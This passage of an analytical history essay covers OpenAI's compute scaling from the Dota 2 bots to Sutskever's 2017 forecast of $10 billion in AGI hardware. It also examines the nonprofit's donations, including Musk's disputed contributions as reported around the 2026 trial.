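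By "larger", Sutskever meant larger than the experiments of June 2017, which used a thousand or more cores. By the time OpenAI finished the 1v1 bot, it was using 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs. The 5v5 bot of June 2018 used 128,000 cores and 256 faster GPUs, and played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day. Measured in cores, the 5v5 experiments were perhaps a hundred times larger than those of June 2017, but only about twice as large as the final 1v1 experiments.

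### The losses in 2018 and the win in 2019

On 5 August 2018 the 5v5 bot, now called OpenAI Five, won two games against a team of five very strong players, four of them former professionals. It lost a third after the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes. Irpan (2018) had seen no sign in June that its progress was levelling off. He gave it about a 50% chance of beating a professional team at The International that August.

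OpenAI's bots lost both their games at The International in 2018. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming beat them in 51 minutes and a group of Chinese stars beat them in 45, though OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. The human players also trapped the bots in situations they could not escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*. OpenAI had changed an important rule about how heroes receive items only six days before, but it did not blame the losses on that. It thought the system needed more training and bug fixes, and less hand-written logic.

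By then OpenAI was already putting the vast majority of the project's computing into a single model. It had no large reserve of machines to add, so it trained that model for longer. The run covered 180 days of training over ten months, used up to 1,536 optimiser GPUs at once and gave the bot about 45,000 years of play. Concentrating the computing on one model fits the other half of Sutskever's forecast, that there would be fewer experiments.

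On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 competitive games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them, losing 42. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team gave up before the end, sometimes before the game had properly started. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

The estimate of "at least ten times larger" was correct and rather cautious for a bot that could beat the best human team. The final model took about 96 times as much computation as the 1v1 bot.

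### How much of the improvement came from computing

OpenAI attributed the difference between the losses in August and the win in April to "8x more training compute". The April version beat the August one in 99.9% of games. But the team had also made the network more than three times as large, given it new information about the game and let it take new actions. The team could make these changes without restarting training because it had developed a technique called surgery, which transfers an old network's skills to one with a different structure.

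After beating OG, the team trained a new bot, Rerun, from random parameters, this time using the final settings throughout. In two months and with about a fifth of the computing, Rerun reached a win rate of over 98% against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI could not have made this saving the first time, though, because it found those settings through the longer original run.

The team also saved a lot of computing by using human knowledge of the game. It rewarded its bots for things like gaining gold and killing enemies, as well as for winning. When it rewarded a 1v1 bot based only on whether it won or lost, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and ended up at a semi-professional level.

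Adding machines sped up training, but much less than proportionally. In small tests of early training, a batch eight times as large reached the same skill about 2.5 times as fast, so it used roughly three times as much computing in total. By contrast, Facebook's ImageNet system had lost only about 10% of its efficiency when it grew 32-fold. Berner and colleagues suspected that large batches would help more later in training, when the bot has harder things to learn.

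The petaflop/s-day figures also cover only the optimiser GPUs, which made up about 30% of the cost. The GPUs used to choose actions made up another 30%, the CPUs that ran the games 30%, and everything else 10%. The complete run therefore cost about 3.3 times as much as the optimisers alone, not including failed experiments.

### From Dota to other problems

Sutskever's June 2017 email described self-play as "a key path to AGI". He argued that agents of equal ability always challenge each other, however clever they already are, so their only solution is to keep becoming more intelligent, without limit. The Dota project supports the claim that equal opponents keep challenging each other. OpenAI Five kept getting better for ten months, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. But the matches tested only how well the agents played Dota, so they don't show whether the agents were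 becoming more intelligent in other ways.

Berner and colleagues made the narrower prediction that the same methods would work for any contest between two sides that a laboratory can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Most paid work doesn't fit that description, because it often has no opponent or clear winner, and mistakes do more harm in a real office or factory than in a simulator. OpenAI admitted that needing so much experience could make the approach impractical outside simulations. In one encouraging case, though, it used the same training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block around entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to a physical hand.

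More computing did not quickly solve every problem in Dota either. OpenAI Five beat OG in a version of the game with only 17 of the 117 heroes. The team had spent several weeks training it with up to 25 heroes. With the larger pool, the bot reached about the 95th percentile of players, but it was not learning fast enough to reach a professional level in time. OpenAI did not know whether it needed a larger network, better-matched opponents or just more training.

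## The estimates of June and July 2017: from 600 GPUs to $10 billion

Sutskever made the case for much bigger computers in two emails, which OpenAI published with some redactions in December 2024. In the first, dated 12 June 2017, he began a series of fortnightly updates for Musk and asked for ten times as many GPUs. In the second, dated 12 July, with the subject line "The business of building AGI", he predicted that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Both emails are mostly lists of short claims written for people who already knew the project, so they leave out some of the reasoning.

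### The case for a bigger cluster

In June Sutskever wrote that a cluster could be used to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments side by side, and that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He did not explain how he got the figure, which would be hard to measure, so he probably meant "nearly all". The claim is also hard to reconcile with an example he gave in July, Google's automated search for better image classifiers. If he meant the search by Zoph and Le, it consisted of 12,800 small training runs.

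Sutskever's next claim had better support, because Facebook and other groups had shown that hundreds of GPUs could work on a single experiment. He wrote that a laboratory could now run an experiment 100 times as big as one machine could handle, in about the same time. He concluded that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had become 10 to 100 times larger.

That conclusion assumes that laboratories compete mainly on results that need large experiments. This was true for Dota but less true for language. Google published the transformer that same June, and training it took well under a hundredth of the computing that Google's first classifier search had used.

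Sutskever then asked for more GPUs, writing that OpenAI had enough CPUs but needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months "to be capable of accomplishing our projects even in theory".

Musk thanked him 13 minutes later. The next morning, 13 June, he added that they should figure out "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint". OpenAI quotes this reply under a heading about needing billions of dollars, but neither man had mentioned a sum. Musk seems to have been agreeing to buy or borrow more computers and hoping to do it cheaply.

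When OpenAI needed more computing for the Dota project in 2017, Musk personally called Microsoft's Nadella to request a further discount, and Nadella agreed, according to a court document quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. But Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could no longer afford to subsidize OpenAI "once the bill started going up", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

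### The seven-to-ten-day rule

Sutskever began the July email by writing that neural networks were among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI. He wrote that the past five years had shown they were right all along and had only lacked modern hardware.

He then argued that breakthroughs had "consistently happened" with models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He reasoned that if an experiment takes longer, researchers struggle to keep all the details in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they just train a bigger model.

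The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

computation = number of GPUs × useful speed of each GPU × training time

If researchers will not wait more than ten days, the last term is fixed, and a larger run requires more or faster GPUs. This is why Sutskever thought hardware "defines the surface of potential AI breakthroughs".

He cited no training runs to support the rule, and the ones described above fit it only loosely. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days. Google's first search for classifier designs took 28 days. OpenAI's Dota system later trained for 180 days. By the equation, training for 180 days instead of 7 to 10 is equivalent to using 18 to 26 times as many machines.

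Sutskever called the rule "a statement about human psychology more than about AI". It may well describe how researchers like to work when they are still guessing at a method and need to try another one soon. A team that already knows its method works can leave a run going for months, as the Dota team did.

### From hardware to ideas

Sutskever thought that AI needed good researchers as well as fast computers. He compared it with particle physics, where good physicists are essential but no amount of cleverness makes up for an accelerator that is too small. Similarly, he wrote that all past failures to build AGI "may have been caused by computers being too slow".

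He also listed several ideas still missing. Nobody knew how to get a system to use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, how to make it curious, how to have it discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or how to prepare it for situations unlike its training. He had named the first of these problems in February 2016.

His view of where the ideas would come from had changed. In 2016 he had given most of the credit to top people. Now he thought that if researchers had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found".

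This is probably the weakest step in the argument. AlexNet is a good example of an old idea that started working once computers were fast enough, but people remember the ideas that eventually worked, and plenty of others may have failed on fast computers too. The claim is also hard to test, because a believer can always reply to a failed experiment that the computer was still too small. Sutskever didn't specify how big a computer an idea would have to fail on before he changed his mind.

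### How many GPUs the rivals had

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs and that FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He did not explain how he reached them, though he had worked at Google until 2015 and presumably still knew people there.

The last column of this table illustrates how long each cluster would take to repeat Google's first classifier search, which used 22,400 GPU-days, if all the GPUs were equally fast and never sat idle.

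| Cluster | GPUs | Multiple of OpenAI's 600 | Time to repeat Google's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2017 | 600 | 1 | 37 days |
| OpenAI, as requested | 5,000 | 8 | 4.5 days |
| FAIR | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 | 27–36 hours |
| Google Brain | 100,000 | 167 | 5 hours |

So even if OpenAI had stopped all its other work, it could not have repeated the search on 600 GPUs in Sutskever's window of 7 to 10 days, but with 5,000 it could have done so in less than a week. Sutskever did not give this as his reason for choosing 5,000, though he did mention that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and that DeepMind allocated 50 GPUs to each researcher. OpenAI's 600 GPUs amounted to about 11 for each of its 55 employees. The requested cluster would have provided about 60 for each of the 80 people OpenAI planned to have by January 2018, close to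 DeepMind's allowance.

Sutskever also used the estimates to explain Google Brain's success. He wrote that its results were impressive "because they have an order of magnitude or two more GPUs than anyone". That would mean 10 to 100 times as many, but by his own figures Brain had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. Brain also employed many excellent researchers, and GPU counts can't show how much of its success came from them rather than the hardware.

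### Chips that get ten times faster every year

A few paragraphs before the $10 billion figure, Sutskever predicted that hardware for neural networks would speed up tenfold each year for the next four to five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times in total. Under Moore's Law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the gain over that period would be roughly four to six times. He expected the difference to come from new chips designed to do many calculations at once, which suits neural networks.

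That was an extrapolation from chips that companies were still designing, and Sutskever knew it. He wrote that the design of one startup, Cerebras, would put OpenAI far ahead "if they're real" and if OpenAI got exclusive access. He wanted to raise money partly for this purpose.

He based a timetable on the faster chips. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if somebody had the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take a further two to four years of experiments in which many agents competed in a simulation. Counting from July 2017, this puts AGI between 2023 and 2025. He made several shorter-term forecasts with similar confidence, for instance that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and AI would have proved a long-standing unproven theorem.

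With chips like these, a laboratory that spent the same amount every year would be buying 10,000 times as much computing after four years. Sutskever still concluded that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He didn't explain why, but Google could buy or build faster chips too, so OpenAI could only catch up by spending more. He may also have thought that AGI would need far more than a 10,000-fold increase.

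### What 5,000 GPUs would cost

For the next year, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the cost at no more than $12 million in capital spending, to buy the equipment, and $5–6 million in operating spending, to run it. OpenAI would be adding 4,400 GPUs, so the purchase works out at

$12,000,000 / 4,400 ≈ $2,700 per added GPU

Sutskever did not mention whether this included the servers and the fast network connections that Facebook's method relied on. (He noted himself that Facebook had used a specially configured cluster.)

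The $17–18 million total was more than one and a half times what OpenAI had spent on everything in 2016. But it was under 2% of the pledge and Musk did not object, so OpenAI did not need to set up a company to pay for 5,000 GPUs. After meeting Musk on 13 July, Brockman summed up his answer about the GPUs as "do what we need to do".

In the email, Sutskever also planned to increase the staff from 55 people in July 2017 to 200 in January 2020. Although he was asking for hardware, he wrote that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He may have meant that a shortage of people was the immediate problem and a shortage of computers the long-term one. He expected the staff to grow less than fourfold in two and a half years, which was slow compared with the growth he expected in the hardware budget.

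### From $12 million to $10 billion

Sutskever gave a starting figure and an upper limit but no rate of growth. As an illustration, suppose that OpenAI's yearly hardware spending rose from $12 million to $10 billion in four years, the earliest date by which he thought the computers could be fast enough. The yearly growth factor would be

(10,000 / 12)^(1/4) ≈ 5.4

and the purchases would look like this:

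| Year of purchase | Spending that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 2018–19 | $64 million | $77 million |
| 2019–20 | $346 million | $423 million |
| 2020–21 | $1.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2021–22 | $10 billion | $12.3 billion |

Even if OpenAI had received the whole pledge and spent none of it on salaries, the money would have run out in the fourth year. The founders faced roughly this problem. Donors could easily pay for the first step, and perhaps the second, but costs that grow fivefold every year soon exceed what almost any donor can give.

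How fast spending has to grow depends on how one reads the email. Sutskever wrote that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", which sounds like a total and not a yearly budget. This makes little difference, because spending still has to grow by a factor of 5.1 a year if the five purchases add up to $10 billion. The timetable matters more. If spending takes eight years, the late end of his range for AGI, to reach $10 billion a year, it has to grow by a factor of only 2.3 a year. "Less than $10B" could also mean much less, and reaching $1 billion a year in four years would take growth by a factor of about three a year.

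The limit covers only hardware. In the first-year request, operating costs were 40–50% of the purchase price. At the same ratio, $10 billion of machines would cost another $4–5 billion a year to run.

### Where the $10 billion came from

No published document shows how the figure was derived. Sutskever wrote only that "we have reason to believe" it, and the parts of the email that OpenAI released don't include the reason. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that the founders had begun "calculating how much compute an AGI might plausibly require", but it didn't publish the calculation.

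In that post, OpenAI also says the founders all understood that they would need "billions of dollars per year". This is considerably more than a total of under $10 billion, unless OpenAI expected to be finished within a few years. It is closer to a December 2018 email in which Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI may have mistakenly attributed a later estimate to 2017, or the founders may have discussed yearly figures that nobody has released.

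Sutskever's testimony at the 2026 trial hints at how he thought about the size of the machine. He told the jury that "you need the big computer because the brain is a big computer", with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). A synapse connects two neurons, and people often compare it to a parameter in a neural network. A network with one parameter for each synapse would have four million times as many parameters as ResNet-50, the image classifier Facebook had trained in an hour.

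But to turn that into a price, Sutskever would have needed to know how many operations correspond to a synapse, how long a brain-sized network has to train, and how much an operation would cost in the year OpenAI bought the machines. The reports of his testimony contain none of these numbers. According to WIRED, he said OpenAI needed "a lot of dollars" for a computer as big as the human brain. When the judge asked how more computing had helped OpenAI, he compared it to "the difference between an ant and a cat".

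A different assumption about the price of computation could alone change the estimate greatly. Suppose that Sutskever reached $10 billion by assuming that chips would become ten times faster each year for four years at constant prices. If their speed had only doubled each year, they would have become 16 times faster instead of 10,000 times, and the same computer would have cost 625 times as much, or more than $6 trillion. The estimate is therefore most useful as evidence of what the founders believed they had to raise, since in 2017 it was a very poor measure of what AGI would cost.

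### When the founders reached the conclusion

OpenAI's two posts from 2024 both date the realization to "early 2017", but *OpenAI Email Archives* contains no emails between the discussion of Microsoft's offer in September 2016 and Sutskever's update of 12 June 2017. Opinion inside OpenAI was probably shifting during that gap, since Sutskever and others published their experiment with 1,440 processor cores in March. Experiments like that one showed that more machines were useful, but no public document from those months connects such experiments to billions of dollars.

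Sutskever put the $10 billion figure in writing on 12 July and told Musk and Brockman that they should discuss how to get the money, "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control". Brockman met Musk the next day. In Brockman's account of the meeting, Musk thought that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk was still pursuing donors, though, and was about to go to Sun Valley, the Idaho resort where media and technology executives meet every summer, to ask someone to donate.

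A week later, on 20 July, Sutskever's update listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among upcoming work. The next day, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit doing AI research and hardware in 2018.

All of this happened before the match against Dendi on 11 August. At 9:17 that evening Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, asking for a meeting or call the following afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." His wording fits the July emails, since "triggering event" usually implies that a plan is already in place. The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit.

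### The trial testimony about Dota

Witnesses at the 2026 trial gave slightly different accounts. According to Piedmont Exedra's court report, Altman testified that success at Dota made OpenAI realize it had to raise a great deal of money for computers. He thought this was the only way to make AI more capable quickly. He also recalled Musk saying "immediately after the Dota win" that they needed to get more serious about finding "way more capital". In O'Brien's summary, Sutskever saw the victory as the start of the discussion about whether to create a for-profit company.

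That timing cannot be quite right, because the for-profit was on Sutskever's own list three weeks earlier. The witnesses were recalling events from almost nine years before, and they may have used "the Dota win" as shorthand for the whole summer. The bot had been beating stronger and stronger players since June.

The testimony is more convincing about how the win affected people's mood. A public victory over a famous player gave the founders something to show investors, and it seems to have made Musk impatient. Most likely, Sutskever and Brockman became convinced that they needed much more computing in the spring or early summer, they and Musk were considering a for-profit by mid-July, and the match in August prompted the three to start negotiating over it.

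### How far to trust these records

Nearly everything known about these weeks comes from people with a stake in the lawsuit. OpenAI published the July email to show that Musk knew about the costs and had wanted a for-profit himself. Redactions cover the last lines of that email, part of Brockman's plan of 21 July, and the start of Musk's message of 11 August. The missing passages might contain the reasoning behind the $10 billion. The witnesses also had money at stake. WIRED reported that Sutskever's share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion.

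Each side has accused the other of quoting selectively. For example, Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017 include the line "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" (a kind of for-profit company), which helps Musk's case. OpenAI responded in *The truth Elon left out* with a longer extract, in which Sutskever had only "some pref for b-corp" and could also "be made happy in the non-profit world". The added lines soften the conclusion considerably, and the emails from July could also read differently if quoted at greater length.

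The founders made the same argument in public years before Musk sued. When OpenAI announced its new for-profit arm in March 2019, Sutskever wrote on Reddit that it could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing" its investment in computing, as TechCrunch reported. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably", as Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*. So they did not invent the explanation for the trial, but by 2019 they had a new company to justify, and neither remark helps to establish when they reached that conclusion.

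The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote the 2025 book *Empire of AI* about OpenAI, thinks the company's faith in scale came from a belief system its leaders shared and was "not merely a technical conclusion", according to IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*. In her account, Sutskever was an absolutist about neural networks, convinced that a large enough one with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. Altman thought as an entrepreneur and saw rapid scaling as the fastest way to dominate the field, and Brockman was the engineer who would make it happen.

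The July email gives Hao's account some support, especially where Sutskever predicts from a handful of experiments that enough hardware will produce the right algorithms. But his views also changed with the evidence. Less than 18 months earlier he had ranked clusters below people, and since then he had seen dozens of machines speed up a single experiment and a Dota bot overtake OpenAI's testers. Those results were a good reason to want 5,000 GPUs, but the forecast of $10 billion and AGI by about 2025 also required the sort of conviction Hao describes.

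## How much of the pledged billion arrived, 2016–2021

OpenAI's nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2021, about 13% of the billion dollars its backers had announced. TechCrunch calculated this total in 2023 from the nonprofit's Form 990s, its public annual tax returns. OpenAI (2025) gave the same total for 2016 to 2020 in a motion asking the court to reject Musk's claims without a trial. Including 2021 doesn't change the rounded total, because donors gave only $3,066 that year.

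Musk's share is harder to establish because he has cited figures ranging from $38 million to $100 million, and most of his money reached OpenAI through other charities.

### Income and spending by year

The yearly figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the returns ProPublica publishes. Net assets are what the nonprofit owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
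|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 0.003 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Donations more than doubled in 2017 and rose by another half in 2018, but spending grew faster, and OpenAI never built up a reserve. At each year's rate of spending, its net assets would have lasted less than three months at the end of 2016, three months at the end of 2017, and about two weeks at the end of 2018.

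The growth in OpenAI's spending after 2017 came from costs other than salaries. Salaries rose from $6.7 million in 2016 to $14.6 million in 2017, then fell to $13.2 million in 2018. All other spending rose from $4.6 million to $14.0 million to $38.4 million over the same years. Cloud computing made up $2.3 million of this other spending in 2016 and $7.9 million in 2017. The total also includes rent, benefits and other costs, so it is only a rough guide to what OpenAI spent on computers, but computing is the most likely cause of the $24 million increase in 2018.

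In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there, according to the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The nonprofit's returns from 2019 onward show a much smaller organisation, with spending down by more than 90%. One line of the 2019 return shows negative wages of $1.3 million, presumably because the subsidiary had paid the nonprofit back for salaries. Most of the 2019 donations therefore went into the nonprofit's reserves. At the end of 2021 it still had net assets equal to about 15% of everything donors had given it.

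The table leaves out any free or discounted computing OpenAI received, because charities do not count donated services as contributions on Form 990. Under the first draft of the 2016 Microsoft deal, the discount was worth $50 million over three years at list price. Adding the full $50 million would bring the total to about $183 million, but Microsoft was not one of the nine funders behind the pledge, and list prices tend to overstate what a discount is worth.

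### Who gave the money

In its 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. If Musk gave $38 million, the figure he accepted under oath in 2026, the other donors gave about $95 million.

One of OpenAI's largest donors was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant over three years. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board the same year.

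Another donor was Gabe Newell, who runs Valve, the company that makes Dota 2. He gave $20,008,279 in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. This was the second-largest gift on a list of donations from people other than Musk that became public in the lawsuit. In April 2018 Newell was also the only member of OpenAI's informal advisory board. The Dota project probably helped interest him, although his reasons do not appear in the published emails.

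The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) names Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Amazon Web Services, Fidelity Charitable and Alameda Research as other major donors. Alameda was the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Fidelity Charitable manages giving accounts for thousands of people, so it is largely unclear whose money it gave.

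| Donor | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, office rent | $12.7 million | 2016–2020 |
| Elon Musk, other gifts | about $25 million | mostly 2016–2017 |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the Moskovitz–Tuna foundation | $30 million (as announced) | from 2017, over three years |
| Gabe Newell | $20 million | 2018 |
| All others, including Hoffman, Amazon and Alameda | about $45 million | 2016–2021 |
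| Total | $133.2 million | 2016–2021 |

The figure for all others is what remains after subtracting the rest. It assumes that OpenAI received the whole Open Philanthropy grant.

Altman's contribution is unclear. OpenAI's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from him, but by the end of 2016 the nonprofit owed less than $93,000 in total. Either it had repaid the loan, Altman had forgiven it, or he had never provided most of the money.

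Newell and Open Philanthropy, who gave more than a third of the money, were not among the nine funders whose commitment OpenAI announced in 2015. Without their gifts, the total falls to about $83 million, so the nine funders seem to have paid at most 8% of what they pledged.

### Musk's share

Estimates of how much Musk gave have varied widely.

| Date | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
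| March 2023 | about $100 million | Musk, on Twitter |
| May 2023 | about $50 million | Musk, on television |
| May 2023 | about $15 million traceable | TechCrunch |
| March 2024 | less than $45 million | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | about $38 million | The judge, from undisputed evidence |
| April 2026 | $38 million | Musk, under oath |

Fortune (2023) quotes the first of these claims, in which Musk wondered how a nonprofit "to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion. A week later he wrote that he had donated "the first $100M", as The Tribune reported. That cannot be right, because by the end of 2018, ten months after Musk left the board, OpenAI had received only $96.9 million from all its donors together.

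By May, Musk was telling CNBC that he was not sure of the exact number but that it was on the order of $50 million. He may have misremembered. OpenAI had first planned to raise $100 million and later set the same amount as its target for 2018, so he certainly knew that figure.

TechCrunch's figure was too low because of the route the money took. OpenAI did not yet have charitable status when Musk started giving, so it asked him to pay YC.org, Y Combinator's charity, which acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a project that cannot yet offer its donors a tax deduction, and passes the money on. Once OpenAI had charitable status of its own, Musk used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. These work as follows:

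1. The donor pays money into an account at a charity such as Fidelity Charitable and takes the tax deduction immediately.
2. The charity now owns the money. The donor can advise it on where to send the money but has no legal right to insist.
3. The charity sends a grant to the organisation the donor suggested.
4. In its public tax return, the charity lists the grant but does not say whose account it came from.

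In 2023, the returns showed that Fidelity's charity had given money to OpenAI, but not which of its many account holders had suggested it. TechCrunch could therefore trace only part of Musk's giving, and did not show that he gave only $15 million.

In its 2025 motion, OpenAI argued that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and so had no right to sue over how it used the money. He had given to YC.org and the donor-advised funds, which took control of the money, and he had accepted the tax benefits. The judge let the case go to trial anyway, noting that neither side could point to a time when YC.org or one of the funds had failed to pass on Musk's money as he directed. Whatever the legal merits, it makes sense to count the money as Musk's when working out who paid for OpenAI, as OpenAI did in its 2024 post.

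Musk's giving was also less obvious because some of it was rent. According to FindLaw's copy of the judge's order, he paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's leased offices between September 2016 and September 2020, or about $3.2 million a year. That total is a third of everything he gave. Musk put the rent at $3 million a year in testimony reported in The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*.

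During the 2017 negotiations, Musk also offered free Teslas to Sutskever and others at OpenAI. "To be fair, I paid full price for the Teslas," he told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government. His financial manager, Jared Birchall, was later asked about four of them. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom that the two sides had already agreed that Musk gave the cars to OpenAI, which contradicted what he had said that day. This probably mattered to the lawyers because the cars, unlike the cash, did not pass through another charity. The cars hardly affect the total, since four Teslas would have cost well under $1 million.

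Birchall's evidence included a summary of about 60 donations. The published reports do not itemize them, but four years of monthly rent payments would account for 48, leaving about a dozen larger or irregular gifts.

When OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on how far his donations had fallen short of a billion dollars, Musk replied that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. His fame probably helped attract researchers and other donors, but OpenAI still needed money for GPUs.

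### The end of the quarterly gifts

The judge's order describes Musk as giving $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017". Eight such payments would total $40 million, more than the $38 million he gave in all. Subtracting the rent from that $38 million leaves about $25 million, which suggests five quarterly payments.

At $20 million a year, these payments would have covered 70% of OpenAI's 2017 spending. The nonprofit had only enough money for about three months, so one missed payment could quickly cause trouble.

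Musk stopped his payments during the talks about a for-profit company, which broke down over who would control it. On 20 September 2017 he told the other founders to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who later joined OpenAI's board.

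Altman testified that Musk cut off the gifts after he did not get his way, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk said he paused them because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. His email fits his account fairly well, because he demanded a commitment from the others and did not ask for control. But he wrote it during a dispute about control, so it does not rule out Altman's account. It is unclear whether Musk had held back a payment before 20 September.

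OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post that Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations", but did not say how much he gave. Altman told the jury that the pause had left OpenAI in "a very tough position", operating on very little money with an extremely short runway. The tax returns support his claim about the runway, but OpenAI's reserves had been just as thin at the end of 2016, when Musk was still paying. After the pause, however, OpenAI could no longer count on another $5 million every three months.

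Musk's quarterly gifts apparently never resumed, even though he received the assurances he had asked for. He testified that he donated more than $10 million after hearing them. According to the judge's order, he gave just under $10 million after leaving the board in February 2018, all of it for the office. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020.

Those final payments probably made up most of the $2.7 million in donations that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2020, since eight or nine months of rent would come to more than $2 million. That would also explain why donations almost vanished in 2021, when Musk had stopped paying the rent and OpenAI was raising its money from investors.

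### The report of a withdrawn billion

News reports in 2023 gave a more dramatic version of these events. According to The Tribune's summary, Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in early 2018, the other founders rejected his proposal, and he left and "reneged on a $1 billion planned donation".

The documents released since then support parts of this story. Musk did want control, and he left the board in February 2018. But he had stopped his quarterly gifts months earlier, and he kept paying the rent for more than two years after he left. No published document shows a plan for Musk to donate a billion dollars by himself. In a private email in 2015, he had promised to cover whatever the other funders did not provide.

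OpenAI (2025) has encouraged the simpler reading of Musk's promise, writing in its counterclaims against him that he "pledged $1 billion in donations". On that reading, he paid less than 4% of what he promised. If he only guaranteed the other funders' commitments, he left about $867 million unpaid, the difference between the pledge and everything OpenAI received. But he set no date for paying, and OpenAI does not appear to have ever asked him for the full sum.

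In October 2015, two months before the launch, Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, in an email that The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. Musk ended up giving $38 million over about five years, which was more than Altman had first requested but far short of the billion.

### Two forecasts of what donors would give

Two days after Musk's email of 20 September 2017, Zilis sent him a summary, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, of her conversation with Altman. The summary gave the founders' views on how much OpenAI could raise if it remained a nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions but was unsure about more.

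Brockman and Sutskever were the optimists about donations, even though in July they had been planning a for-profit because donations would not be enough. These positions are consistent because even $500 million would be only a twentieth of Sutskever's $10 billion figure. None of the founders was predicting that donors would give billions.

Altman also thought that staying a nonprofit might attract money. He told Zilis that Karnofsky was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit and might offer a larger sum if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million but said Karnofsky had not firmly committed. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half, but no gift of that size appears in its tax returns.

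By the end of January 2018, Brockman had talked to possible funders. He told Musk that they had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments." This is unsurprising, since investors hope to get their money back with a profit. Brockman had already spent months considering a for-profit, so he may have been listening for that answer.

### The 2018 donation drive

OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in donations for 2018 and raised just under $50 million, The Verge reported from Altman's testimony. The exact figure on OpenAI's tax return is $49,917,797.

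It was still OpenAI's best year for donations by a wide margin, but Newell alone gave 40% of the money. Without him, donations would have been about $30 million, slightly less than in 2017. A charity that depends so heavily on one donor has to find an equally generous one the following year, and OpenAI had just seen with Musk how quickly such support could stop.

Musk's departure from the board in February probably made fundraising harder. Altman testified that it affected OpenAI "up and down" and raised questions about whether the organization could get funding without him, according to Bloomberg Government. Musk was by far its most famous backer, and potential major donors would presumably want to know why he had left.

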